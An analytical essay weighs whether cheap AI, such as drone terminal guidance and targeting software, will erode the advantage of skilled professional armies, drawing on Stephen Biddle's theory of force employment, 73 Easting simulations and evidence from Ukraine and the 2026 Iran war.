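# Will AI erode the military advantage of skilled professional forces?

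## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some armed forces train their people for years to carry out difficult tactics together under fire. According to research on land warfare, much of these forces' success comes from how they fight, and less than one might expect comes from the number or newness of their weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) now puts that advantage in doubt. Software, much of it cheap, can do some of what soldiers used to spend years learning, so an army that buys it might be able to skip the training. The lead of well-trained forces would then shrink, perhaps to almost nothing.

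Several writers have made versions of this claim. Rohit Krishnan, an essayist on technology and economics, argues in Freethink's *Cheap AI is causing a power shift in the world’s militaries* that the change starts with military analysis. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, expects AI to favour smaller militaries that are quick with technology, partly because it can help with planning that normally requires a very large staff.

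In 2026, armed forces use AI to guide drones, recognise targets, sort intelligence and draft plans, which is a shorter list than the claim might suggest. Most of the drones in Ukraine are FPV (first-person-view) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, usually straight into the target. Jamming (radio interference) can cut the link between pilot and drone before the drone arrives. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks the target and onboard software flies the last stretch, so the drone can still reach it if the link is cut. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that a Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law supplies guidance modules costing $300 per drone, and that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and often a crew. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Steckler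 works, judge in *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* that drones cannot yet carry out missions consistently on a complex battlefield without human control.

Headquarters use the tools to process information. The US military's Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, pools intelligence from many sources and helps analysts find targets. According to an American intelligence official cited by Steckler, the military could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it had image recognition, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Maven also included Claude, a large language model. Language models can also draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to its commander, though *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes this use as still emerging.

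### Technology, numbers and skill

The claim is easy to misread because "military advantage" can mean several things. An army may have better weapons than its enemy, more weapons or soldiers, or more skill in using what it has. Any one of these can change without the others. Much of the writing on AI and war is about technology and numbers, and either leaves skill out or assumes it.

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that the United States has no discernible lead in drones or AI and will not be able to gain one, because cheap drones are available everywhere and Chinese AI models trail American ones by only a few months. On skill, however, he argues that methods matter more on the battlefield than advanced equipment. For example, Britain, Japan and the United States all had the technology for aircraft carriers.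 Britain was the first to innovate with them, but it gave responsibility for naval aviation to its air force instead of its navy, and by the run-up to the Second World War it had fallen behind the other two.

Scharre also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who studied land wars from 1956 to 1992 and found that opponents were on average less than three years apart in military technology. So armies have usually fought enemies with roughly comparable weapons, and a world in which everyone can buy the same AI would be fairly normal in that respect. It would be a shock mainly to the United States, which got used to a technological lead. Losing a lead in technology is different from losing a lead in skill, and it may even make skill matter more, since less else would separate the two sides.

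The number of weapons a force has is also distinct from its skill. Ukraine will produce seven million drones in 2026, according to *Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), a study of drone training that draws on interviews in Ukraine. Scharre reports that the US Army is acquiring 50,000. That gap comes from factories, budgets and urgency, and it doesn't show whose pilots fly better. RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Zachary Burdette and colleagues, treats quantity versus quality as a competition in its own right.

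The 2026 war between the United States and Iran shows how easily the three are confused. Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones in 39 days, and its attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft. Scharre reasonably reads this as a sign that cheap weapons are narrowing the gap between strong and weak militaries. But Iran fired these weapons in large numbers and from long range at bases and radars, so the attacks are poor evidence about whether a well-drilled battalion still beats a badly drilled one.

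### What military skill consists of

Skill takes several forms, and AI might replace one without affecting another. Molloy's *Lessons Learnt from the War in Ukraine* traces the effects of uncrewed systems from the individual soldier up to strategic command. It makes sense to look at skill over the same range.

An operator's skill is what one person can do with one machine, such as flying a drone through wind and jamming, spotting a vehicle under a net, and hitting it. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* reports that Ukrainian flight schools turn a novice into a basically competent pilot in one to two months. The vice commander of one brigade's drone battalion told the newspaper that the average pilot then needs about three months under a veteran's supervision before flying most missions alone. Matlack and Gill often heard in interviews that up to 80% of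 a mission's success depends on the pilot. This is a rule of thumb common among people who train pilots or make drones, who have some reason to think well of training. Steckler, approaching the question differently, reaches a similar view that most FPV drones are only as effective as the person flying them. A $300 guidance module looks like a bargain compared with four or five months of a person's time, if it really does replace what the pilot learned.

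A small unit needs more than good operators. Its members have to time their movements under fire with one another and with the artillery, engineers and drone crews who support them. Soldiers call the coordination of these different branches combined arms. It is one part of what Biddle calls the modern system, the set of tactics that lets troops survive modern firepower. Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, said in *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?* (2026) that, apart from drone attacks, Russian forces struggle to carry out complicated joint manoeuvres because the soldiers lack the training to understand their orders. An army can evidently be competent with drones and poor at manoeuvre at the same time, so improving its operators need not improve their units. Ukrainian forces have begun to develop new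 approaches to combined arms manoeuvre, which Watling describes in RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*.

Staffs and commanders work on a larger scale, deciding where the main effort goes, who gets the fuel and the shells, and what to do once the plan has failed. Much of this work involves documents, which language models handle well. *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, estimates how much of US Army officers' daily work is exposed to AI. The share is about 47% for intelligence officers, 45% for logisticians, 33% for field artillery officers and 25% for infantry officers, the lowest of 131 specialties. These estimates cover only work in barracks and offices, and AI may affect a task without being able to take it over. But the order is plausible, since AI is more useful to a headquarters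 than to a platoon.

Skill also belongs to the institution, meaning the schools, commands and procedures through which an armed force trains people and corrects its own mistakes. An institution's skill shows in how fast it learns. Matlack and Gill write that a drone built today will be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months, which means that much of what a pilot learned on it also becomes outdated. At one Ukrainian military training centre, the General Staff sets about 70% of the curriculum and leaves the rest to the instructors. The centre also tells its instructors to practise with experienced operators two or three days a month to keep up with changes at the front. For comparison, Steckler notes that the US Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and did not settle on the final version until June 2025.

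*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) concludes that the American gap in adapting to military AI is institutional, not technological. Software probably can't replace skill in adapting, since the people with that skill choose the software and work out what to do with it.

### Skilled and professional

"Skilled" and "professional" usually describe the same soldiers, but the war in Ukraine has shown that they need not. In the traditional sense, a professional soldier belongs to a profession comparable to medicine or law. According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, as Chief of the Australian Army, described the profession as resting on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation. Jurisdiction means the army's particular service to the nation, and self-regulation means that it enforces its own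 ethical and disciplinary standards. Both matter a great deal, but forces win fights mostly through expertise, which people can acquire without a military career.

Many of Ukraine's best drone crews were civilians before the war. In the years before the 2022 invasion, a Ukrainian drone pilot was typically a semi-hobbyist who bought aircraft with his own or donors' money and worked out the tactics himself. Volunteer units then set the first training standards. Matlack and Gill found that just three of the country's large non-governmental training organisations have taught more than 250,000 service members since 2022. A civilian can now sign a contract that guarantees service as a drone operator. Robert Brovdi, who has headed Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces since June 2025, is a former entrepreneur, according to *Ukraine has neutered Putin’s manpower advantage. Victory is in their grasp*.

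These drone crews are still skilled. Kyiv Post interviewed more than 50 pilots, commanders, technicians and manufacturers, who said the training helps produce the most skilled combat drone operators in the world. Nearly all of them added that long experience of flying in combat mattered most. They are Ukrainians judging Ukrainians, but their point about combat experience is not flattery. So if a crew of former civilians outfights a crew of career soldiers, that doesn't show that skill has stopped mattering, because people can also gain skill in war, more quickly than through long service but at greater risk of death. To support the claim about AI, crews with neither long service nor combat experience would have to do about as well as crews with one or the other.

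### Substitute or complement

AI is a substitute for skill if it helps unskilled people more than skilled people, narrowing the gap between them, and a complement to skill if it helps skilled people more, widening the gap. Evidence that AI helps untrained people is not enough to show that it is a substitute, because it might help trained people even more.

In an invented example, a trained drone crew without AI hits its target 60% of the time and an untrained crew 20%, a ratio of 3. If giving both crews an AI system raises the trained crew's hit rate to 75% and the untrained crew's to 70%, the ratio falls to about 1.1. If it instead raises the trained crew's rate to 90% and the untrained crew's to only 25%, the ratio rises to 3.6.

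| Invented case | Trained crew hits | Untrained crew hits | Ratio | Drones per hit, trained | Drones per hit, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60% | 20% | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| AI as substitute | 75% | 70% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| AI as complement | 90% | 25% | 3.6 | 1.1 | 4.0 |

The ratio is how many times more drones the untrained crew must launch to score the same number of hits as the trained crew. Both crews improve with AI in both versions, so evidence that novices improve would fit either one, and only the ratio shows whether the advantage is eroding.

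In the example, both sides also have the AI, as the word "cheap" implies. If only one side had it, that side would have a technological advantage, which is a separate question.

Real figures seldom separate novices from veterans. Steckler cites a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%. Because the figure combines all crews, it doesn't show whether novices or veterans gained more, and the two possibilities point to opposite conclusions about trained forces. The answer may also differ from task to task, since AI could substitute for a pilot's manual skill while complementing a commander's judgement.

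Writers fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that force employment, meaning the doctrine and tactics by which a force uses its people and weapons, has decided land battles through a century of new technology and will continue to do so with AI. The second holds that AI moves skill out of people and into machines that anyone can buy, allowing what the political scientist Michael Horowitz calls precise mass, the use of cheap, accurate weapons in large numbers. In the third camp, *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022) argues that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, which means people matter more in war than they did before.

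## The case that skill in using forces decides battles

The fullest argument that the way armies use their forces decides land battles is Stephen Biddle's book *Military Power* (2004). Biddle asks why, in large land wars between armies with heavy weapons, some forces destroy more of the enemy, gain or hold more ground and finish sooner, while losing fewer of their own people. The book doesn't cover guerrilla or naval wars, or who wins a war in the end, which also depends on politics and resolve.

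Biddle was arguing against two older answers, which The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) describes alongside his own. The first is that the bigger side wins, whether size means troops, money or factories. The old rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender is a version of this. The second is that technology decides. A new weapon might favour attackers or defenders everywhere, as people say of the tank and the machine gun, or the side with better weapons might win. Biddle compared the usual measures of size and technology with the results of past wars and found that they predicted the winner little better than chance. He admitted that judgements about tactics and leadership had also predicted poorly, so he needed to state precisely which tactics mattered and why.

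### Firepower and exposure

Weapons have grown steadily deadlier since about 1900, but mostly against people and vehicles that the enemy can see and hit. By 1914, crossing open ground in a mass was nearly suicidal, and better artillery, tanks, aircraft and guided missiles have since made it so at greater distances from the enemy. They have increased the danger much less for troops who are well dug in behind a hill, because the hill shields them from shells and makes them hard to target with guided missiles.

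An army therefore needs a way to move and fight without being seen. By 1918 the armies on the Western Front had worked one out, known as the modern system.

Attacking soldiers spread out in small groups and use ditches, woods and folds in the ground for cover. They can't cross every gap unseen, so some of them, together with the artillery, fire at the defenders to keep their heads down while the others move. This suppression works even if it kills nobody. The leaders of these small groups have to choose their own routes, since nobody further back can see the ground. Tanks, infantry, guns and engineers also have to cover one another's weaknesses. A tank can withstand most fire from the front, but a soldier with a rocket in a ditch behind it can destroy it. On a larger scale, the attacking general thins out most of the front to gather a strong force in one place, breaks through there, and sends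 reserves through the gap before the defender can close it.

Defenders use many of the same methods. They hide, dig in, and spread their positions over a long distance from front to back instead of putting everyone in the first line. The attacker chooses where to attack, so it will usually have more troops there, but it must then fight through one position after another, moving further from the ground and artillery plan it prepared. This gives the defender time to bring up its reserves and counterattack, but without reserves a deep defence only delays defeat.

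All this is hard to do. An attack is easiest to control when everyone advances in a line, but troops in a line are easy to kill. When they scatter and hide instead, sergeants have to make decisions that a colonel might once have made, and supporting fire has to stop just before friendly troops reach the area it is hitting.

The system is also politically difficult to adopt. Defence in depth means giving up some territory at the start, and a large force trained to counterattack can look to neighbours like an invasion force. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to want junior officers who act on their own initiative. In armies divided by class or ethnicity, commanders may not trust their subordinates to do so either. Short conscription leaves too little time to learn, and training lacks the industrial lobbies that weapons have. As a result, many armies never master the system, including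 some that can afford excellent equipment.

Suppose a new sensor doubles the distance at which a gun can hit a tank in the open. An army that has mastered the modern system loses a little more, because it seldom leaves tanks in the open, while an army that hasn't mastered it loses far more. The sensor widens the gap between those two armies but changes little in a fight between two armies that both hide well. Similarly, extra troops help only if they live long enough to fight.

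Kugler (2005), in a review of *Military Power*, takes Biddle to mean that doctrine matters about as much as numbers and technology. Biddle in fact argues that doctrine has mattered more than either. But in his theory, weapons still have a very large effect on armies that expose themselves.

Biddle found that the average technology gap between opponents was small. This modestly supports the theory, because a gap that small can't explain most lopsided battles. But an average can hide exceptions, and the Gulf War of 1991 looked like a very large one.

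### Operations Michael and Goodwood

In *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, Owens (2006) points out that Biddle chose case studies in which numbers or technology ought to have explained the result. These are harder tests of Biddle's theory than randomly chosen cases would have been.

On 21 March 1918, the Germans launched Operation Michael on the Somme and broke through on a scale that the Western Front had not seen since the trenches were dug. After more than three years of stalemate, an attack like this would have been expected to fail, because the Germans had few tanks and only a limited advantage in numbers, and the dominant weapons, artillery and machine guns, supposedly favoured the defender. Biddle credits the breakthrough to German assault tactics, which were close to the full offensive half of the modern system, and to the shallow British defences, which had too little behind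 the front line to stop an attacker who got past it.

Other writers have credited the breakthrough to the thick fog that morning, or to the mass of German troops at the point of attack. Biddle finds these explanations insufficient. Still, good German tactics met poorly laid out British defenses in the same battle, so we can't tell from Michael how much each contributed. The Germans also failed to turn the breakthrough into a decisive result.

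Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, was nearly the reverse. The British had superior numbers, a huge advantage in the air and massed tanks, the weapon that was supposed to have given the advantage back to the attacker. But they attacked on a narrow front, and their armour moved in the open with too little help from infantry and artillery. The Germans had hidden their positions, arranged them in depth and kept strong reserves, and the attack stalled.

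Biddle rejects two rival explanations for the outcome: that German tanks were better, and that General Montgomery, the British commander, never meant to break out. The second matters more, because if Montgomery wasn't trying to break out, his failure to do so proves little. But even if he only wanted to tie down German armour, he would hardly have wanted to lose so many tanks doing it.

### Desert Storm

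Biddle's theory grew out of his earlier work on the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) asked why only 240 of the coalition's 795,000 soldiers died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel lost soldiers at more than ten times that rate in its 1967 victory, and most forecasts of coalition losses had been more than ten times too high. Many people concluded that precision weapons and information technology had brought about a revolution in warfare.

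The usual explanations fit the evidence badly. At least 600 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing in the divisions known to have resisted the ground attack, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. The American M1A1 tank's advanced armour and thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, are also a poor explanation, because US Marines in 1960s tanks that had neither lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's National Training Center in California, a resident unit that plays the enemy with simulated Soviet-designed T-72s almost always beats visiting units in M1A1s.

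Iraqi incompetence alone doesn't explain the coalition's low losses either. The Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 were also badly outclassed, yet their attackers lost soldiers at ten or more times the coalition's rate.

Biddle argued that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, stood and fought, but they made mistakes that any Western army would have trained its soldiers to avoid. They heaped sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The heaps were the only landmarks in a flat desert, and American shells went straight through them. The Guard laid almost no mines and barely used its artillery. Its outposts didn't report the attack, and its commanders didn't take the silence as a sign of trouble. After weeks of bombing, many crews were sheltering away from their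 vehicles, and some mistook the first tank shells for another air raid.

The battle of 73 Easting shows the result. On 26 February, in a sandstorm, a single American cavalry troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles destroyed 37 T-72s and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire. They hit with 182 of 215 shots, at ranges of up to 2,000 metres. So the Americans were exploiting Iraqi mistakes with very good technology, which they also used very well.

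### Refighting 73 Easting

Biddle was working at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which had worked with the US Army and a Pentagon research agency to reconstruct this battle vehicle by vehicle on a computer. He could therefore change one condition and run the fight again. He varied two Iraqi mistakes (bad positions and no warning), two American technical advantages (thermal sights and control of the air) and the American formation, which he either kept tight, as in the real battle, or let become strung out, as a poorly trained unit's might.

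| Iraqi mistakes | American technology | American formation | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both advantages | Tight | 2 |
| None | Both advantages | Tight | Almost 50 |
| No warning only | Both advantages | Tight | 5 |
| Bad positions only | Both advantages | Tight | About 2 |
| Bad positions only | Control of the air only | Tight | 39 |
| Both | Control of the air only | Tight | 16 |
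| Both | Neither | Tight | 40 |
| Both | Both advantages | Strung out | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made neither mistake, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, even with all their technology. Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. Thermal sights let the Americans see much further than the Iraqis in a sandstorm, but they couldn't see the Iraqi tanks, which stayed below ground level until the Americans came close.

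The results also roughly support the claim that technology widens the gap. Against the Iraqis who made both mistakes, the Americans' two advantages cut their losses from 40 vehicles to 2, a saving of 38. Against the Iraqis who made neither, the Americans lost almost 50 of their 68 vehicles even with both advantages, so the technology can't have saved more than about 20. It saved at least about twice as many vehicles against the poorly handled defence, and perhaps far more.

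Correcting only one mistake did the Iraqis almost no good when the Americans had all their equipment. American losses rose from 2 to 5 in one case and barely changed in the other. A mistake hurt the defender much less when the attacker had no thermal sights. So the better the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can make, and an army that is improving may see little benefit until it has improved a great deal.

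Simulated soldiers don't panic or get tired, and these runs covered only two of the Iraqis' many mistakes. More importantly, *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) explains that the model gives every soldier American standards of performance except where the analyst adds a mistake. The simulated Iraqis who did so well without those mistakes were in effect American-quality troops in Iraqi tanks. Very few armies are that good. If Biddle is right, skill protects an army from better technology, but most armies don't have enough of it to be safe.

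### The dispute over the Gulf War

Four critics answered Biddle in the journal *International Security* in 1997. By Biddle's account, Thomas Keaney implied that air technology had been the main cause. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited situation awareness, meaning knowledge of where one's own and the enemy's forces are. Their view seems to me closer to Biddle's than the tone of the exchange suggests, because much at 73 Easting depended on who saw whom first, and Iraqi mistakes largely decided that.

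Daryl Press made the challenge most relevant to AI. He argued that either superior skill or superior technology alone would have been enough to produce a lopsided victory. If technology alone was enough, an army with good enough machines might not need much skill.

Press cited the fight at the Burqan oil field as evidence that skill was enough, because Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi counterattack there without loss. Biddle replied that defenders have often done this, and that the coalition mostly attacked prepared positions, which is much more dangerous. Press cited the battle of Wadi al Batin as evidence that technology was enough, because Iraqi tanks fired at American ones from close range and still lost badly. Press concluded that the M1 was nearly invulnerable whatever the defenders' skill. But at least 76 T-72s fired from stationary positions at exposed targets and scored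 only 4 to 11 hits, which is very poor shooting. They still destroyed four M1s by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear.

Biddle has the stronger argument about these battles. He also objected, fairly, that Press had changed the question from why losses were uniquely low to why the victory was one-sided. But Biddle concedes that skill alone had already given Israel a one-sided victory in 1967, so the new technology of 1991 greatly reduced the losses in a familiar kind of victory.

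Neither of them had a battle from 1991 in which a poorly trained army with better machines fought a well-trained army with worse ones. Such a battle would be the right test for cheap AI. The closest evidence comes from the National Training Center, where the well-drilled unit with older tanks usually wins. But that unit's soldiers fight on the same ground month after month, and nobody fires live shells at them.

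### Tactics, wealth and politics

The standard lists of battles don't record tactics, as Biddle and Long acknowledge in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, so the statistical chapter of *Military Power* has to test the theory indirectly. Biddle reports that the data fit it better than they fit theories based on numbers or technology. This gives the theory some support, but it doesn't directly show that armies using the modern system win.

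Ryan Grauer and Michael Horowitz tried to observe this in 2012, and found that armies that used the modern system were more likely to win. Their test has its own weaknesses. They chose decisive battles, which one can identify only after knowing how the war ended, and they counted victories without accounting for losses. China won the Lang Son campaign against Vietnam in 1979, but suffered such heavy losses that it decided against going on to Hanoi. Horowitz, who later coined the term "precise mass", had earlier praised Biddle's work. *Evolution or Revolution?* (Horowitz and Rosen, 2005) called Biddle's book a major contribution to the analysis of military power.

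Another objection is that skill may be a by-product of something else. Biddle and Long studied why some armies fight better than others, measuring performance by enemy soldiers killed for each soldier lost. They found that education and other human capital, good relations between soldiers and politicians, and a Western cultural background explained most of the advantage that other scholars had credited to democracy. They regard these factors as the deeper causes of good tactics.

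The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks there is one deeper cause, economic development. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010), he examined 381 battles fought since 1900 and found that income per person was the best single predictor of who won. Once he held income constant, democracy, culture and the other intangible factors explained little. Rich countries have better technology, better infrastructure and better-educated leaders, and poor countries can't make up for lacking these by spending more on their armies.

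I think this objection is serious but less damaging than it looks. The 381 battles come from only 18 of the century's 46 wars between states, and 85% of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Those countries were usually both richer and better trained than their enemies, so it is hard to separate the two advantages in this data. Wealth might also help armies win by making them more skilled, since it gives them recruits who can read a map and officers who can plan. In that case Beckley has explained where skill comes from, and Biddle's account of what it does in battle still stands. If wealth helps mainly by buying better equipment, cheap AI could help poor armies catch up.

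The best way to tell the two theories apart is to find a poor army that was skilled and a richer one that wasn't. *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World* (Biddle and Zirkle, 1996) compares how North Vietnam and Iraq used advanced imported air defences. North Vietnam was much poorer, yet it got far more out of its equipment. Biddle and Zirkle trace the difference to politics. Saddam Hussein feared his own officers and ran his armed forces accordingly, while North Vietnam's leaders and soldiers trusted one another enough to train properly and adapt. Beckley treats Vietnam as an exception to his rule, but it is an awkward one because it is just the kind of case on which the two theories disagree. But in 1991 Iraq also faced stealth aircraft and a much stronger air campaign than North Vietnam had, so politics can't explain the whole difference.

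The criticism Owens considers most important is that the better army often loses the war. Historians broadly agree that the German army fought more effectively than its opponents in both world wars, but Germany lost both because the Allies had far more material and its leaders made terrible strategic choices. Henderson and Bayer's *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* is compatible with this. It finds that across whole wars between states, relative military capabilities had the strongest effect on victory, followed by wealth and then democracy. Biddle could accept all of this because his theory is about battles, but this evidence does limit what a skilled professional force can expect from its skill in a long war.

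### What the theory predicts about AI

On Biddle's account, AI that finds targets faster or steers drones into them more reliably is the latest in a long line of inventions that make exposure more dangerous. It should therefore hurt unskilled forces most. An army that parks its vehicles in the open, talks carelessly on the radio or bunches up on roads will lose many more vehicles, while an army that hides and disperses well will lose only somewhat more than before. So if both sides buy the same AI, skill should matter more. Biddle has similarly interpreted the war in Ukraine as an evolution in warfare rather than a revolution.

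The simulations suggest that software that replaces one skill may be worth very little to an army that lacks the others. An AI system that gave the Iraqis of 1991 perfect early warning, and changed nothing else, would have corrected one of their two simulated mistakes, and the Americans would still have lost about 2 vehicles. Attackers also need skill, even with better machines. With exactly the same equipment, the strung-out American formation lost more than ten times as many vehicles as the tight one.

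Two developments would undo the prediction. One is a technology that reliably finds and destroys targets however well they hide, since the modern system would then protect nobody. Biddle saw no such technology coming in 2004. The other is AI that takes over the difficult parts of the modern system. Soldiers used all the technology in Biddle's evidence, including sights, guns and aircraft, with more or less skill. None of it could work out where an untrained crew should dig in, or detect that the outposts had gone quiet and sound the alarm.

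## The case that cheap AI will level the field

The argument that AI will level the field is consistent with all of Biddle's findings about past battles. Hiding, dispersing and coordinating under fire may well have decided those battles, but until now only trained people could do these things, and some well-placed observers expect machines to do more and more of them.

Their case has three parts. Skill moves from people into software, which an army can copy. Accurate weapons become cheap enough for a weaker side to field far more of them than before. And the technology comes from commercial companies, so it soon reaches everyone. Any one of these could be true without the others, and nobody discussed here argues all three. The arguments come from Horowitz, who worked on new weapons at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024; David Petraeus, a retired American general and former head of the CIA; Scharre;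 and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google and now founds companies that develop drones for Ukraine, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

### Skill that an army can copy

Training a second drone pilot costs about as much as training the first. Pilots also need sleep, and their experience is lost when they die. Guidance software is expensive to develop, but each further copy costs almost nothing, and the software survives when a drone crashes. It needs retraining when the enemy changes its camouflage, but engineers do that once and send the update to every drone, whereas an army has to teach each pilot separately.

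Schmidt told Gardels in *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here* that Ukrainian drone units caused 96% of Russian casualties in March 2026, and that the drone operator is now the most valuable target on the battlefield. Ukrainians would rather kill a Russian operator than destroy a tank. An army can't count on keeping its best pilots if the enemy hunts them first, so both sides have a strong incentive to move pilots farther from the front or do without them.

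According to UK Defence Journal, Petraeus argued in a September 2026 lecture at the House of Lords that once drones are fully autonomous, the number of pilots will no longer limit how many can fly. He told Hauschild (2026), in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus*, that pilots now sit at a joystick for 30 to 60 minutes at a time. At 45 minutes a flight, one pilot can fly about 13 drones in a ten-hour shift, and buying more drones doesn't raise that number.

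An army may even be able to copy combat experience, which Ukrainian pilots value more than training. *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), a Reuters interview in the Cyprus Mail with Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI research centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, describes Brave1 Dataroom, a Ukrainian project that shares battlefield data with allied countries so that they can train their software on it. In August 2026 Ukraine also gave Britain access to a second large collection. A country that hasn't fought a major war for decades can therefore give its drones something like combat experience, though it can't do the same for its soldiers.

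Flying one drone well is probably easier to automate than coordinating different branches, which the modern system also requires. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) expect drones, ground vehicles and sensors to form units as large as a battalion that coordinate without human help. Today a staff works out the options, a commander chooses one, subordinates pass on the order and pilots carry it out. A formation that received its instructions before the battle would skip most of those steps and keep operating after jamming cut its links.

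The main example for this view is an attack in December 2024, when Ukraine's 13th National Guard brigade struck Russian positions near Kharkiv with unmanned systems alone. Ground vehicles laid and cleared mines and fired on the defenders while drones watched and bombed from above. The attack destroyed the positions without exposing any soldiers in the initial assault, and infantry then took the ground. But the combined-arms skill still came from human pilots, who sat in separate places, watched shared video and timed their moves by hand. For cheap AI to level the field, software would have to supply that skill too.

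Cheap AI can't level the field yet. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike a target on their own, while people steer millions remotely. Hauschild cites a Washington think tank's 2025 judgement that drone swarms were still limited to small experiments, and a Ukrainian defence source who thought large swarms were not currently achievable. This part of the case is a forecast, but it deserves weight because AI has improved quickly in other areas.

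Tsvok has similar hopes for headquarters. He wants a single operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from a frontline unit up to strategic command. If the war continues, he expects it to become a "war of operating systems" within three to five years.

In 2025 Horowitz told James Lindsay, in *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, that autocratic governments don't trust their own people and so have more reason to replace them with AI. He meant this as a warning about accidents, but it also bears on the fear of coups and the short conscription that, in Biddle's account, keep many armies from learning the modern system. If software could make the decisions that the modern system leaves to junior leaders, an army could have those decisions made without training officers who might plot a coup or conscripts who leave after a year. The armies that politics has kept unskilled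 would then gain the most.

### Numbers with accuracy

Horowitz (2024) writes in *Battles of Precise Mass* that the side with more troops and equipment has usually been more likely to win, although smaller forces that prepared better have sometimes won. In the 1970s the United States could not match the number of Soviet tanks, so it turned to precision. A programme called Assault Breaker combined sensors, early guidance systems and long-range weapons so that American forces could destroy the later waves of a Soviet attack before they reached the front. Precision then let the United States shrink its forces. Its air force and fleet are now about a third of their 1965 size, although each aircraft and ship can do much more damage.

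Accuracy used to be expensive, which favored rich professional forces. Schmidt writes that an army could either fire a great deal of artillery inaccurately or fire a few expensive guided weapons accurately. Cheap drones, cheap sensors and satellite navigation have largely removed the need to choose, making possible "precise mass", the use of accurate weapons in large numbers. Horowitz puts the price of an Iranian-designed Shahed-136 attack drone at $10,000 to $50,000 and that of a long-range American air-launched missile at $1 million to $2 million, so one missile costs as much as 20 to 200 drones. The drones carry smaller warheads, and defenders shoot most of them down. But Horowitz and Kahn (2026), in *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, treat stopping 80% of a salvo as a good result for Ukraine, and at that rate four drones out of 20 still arrive.

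Low prices also reduce the value of skill, even if AI adds no skill at all. Without AI, the invented crews described earlier needed about 1.7 drones per hit if trained and 5 if not. At $500 a drone, a price Schmidt mentions, training saves about $1,700 per hit. If each shot cost $1 million, training would save more than $3 million per hit. A poor army can afford to waste a few $500 drones. But the untrained crew launches three times as often, which gives the enemy three times as many chances to find it.

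It is less clear that large numbers of cheap weapons favour the weaker side. Horowitz argues that countries of every size can gain striking power this way, and Horowitz and Kahn say the same of the most powerful states, provided they invest. The United States has already copied the Shahed. According to *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026), the American version, called LUCAS, went from concept to readiness in about 18 months, and American forces used it against Iran on 28 February 2026. Horowitz also thinks cheap weapons complement tanks and artillery and won't make them obsolete. If so, an army that can afford both would have the edge, and this part of the levelling case depends heavily on rich states being slow to buy cheap weapons.

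### Technology that nobody can keep

Horowitz uses stealth aircraft to explain why technological leads used to last longer. The aircraft were expensive and complicated and had no commercial market, so any country that wanted them had to pay for the research itself. The United States developed them first and gained an enormous advantage. Drones and AI are cheaper, and private companies develop much of the technology for their own customers. Horowitz told Lindsay that essentially any country can now carry out some kind of precision strike, and so can militant groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. Their weapons are worse than an American Tomahawk missile but still dangerous. Milley and Schmidt noted in 2024 that both insurgents and governments in Myanmar and Sudan were already fighting with unmanned vehicles and algorithms.

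Scharre's *Foreign Affairs* essay extends the argument to language models. Chinese companies train their models partly on the answers of American models, a technique called adversarial distillation, which saves them much of the cost of catching up. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trailed the best models overall by three months. American forces used language models in the Iran war to prioritise targets and put together strikes. Scharre expects every military and armed group to have access to such tools.

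Developers can slow the spread of advanced AI capabilities by holding models back. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in April 2026 that the most advanced AI cyber capabilities of that time would be openly available in 12 to 18 months. That is still a short lead compared with the one stealth technology provided.

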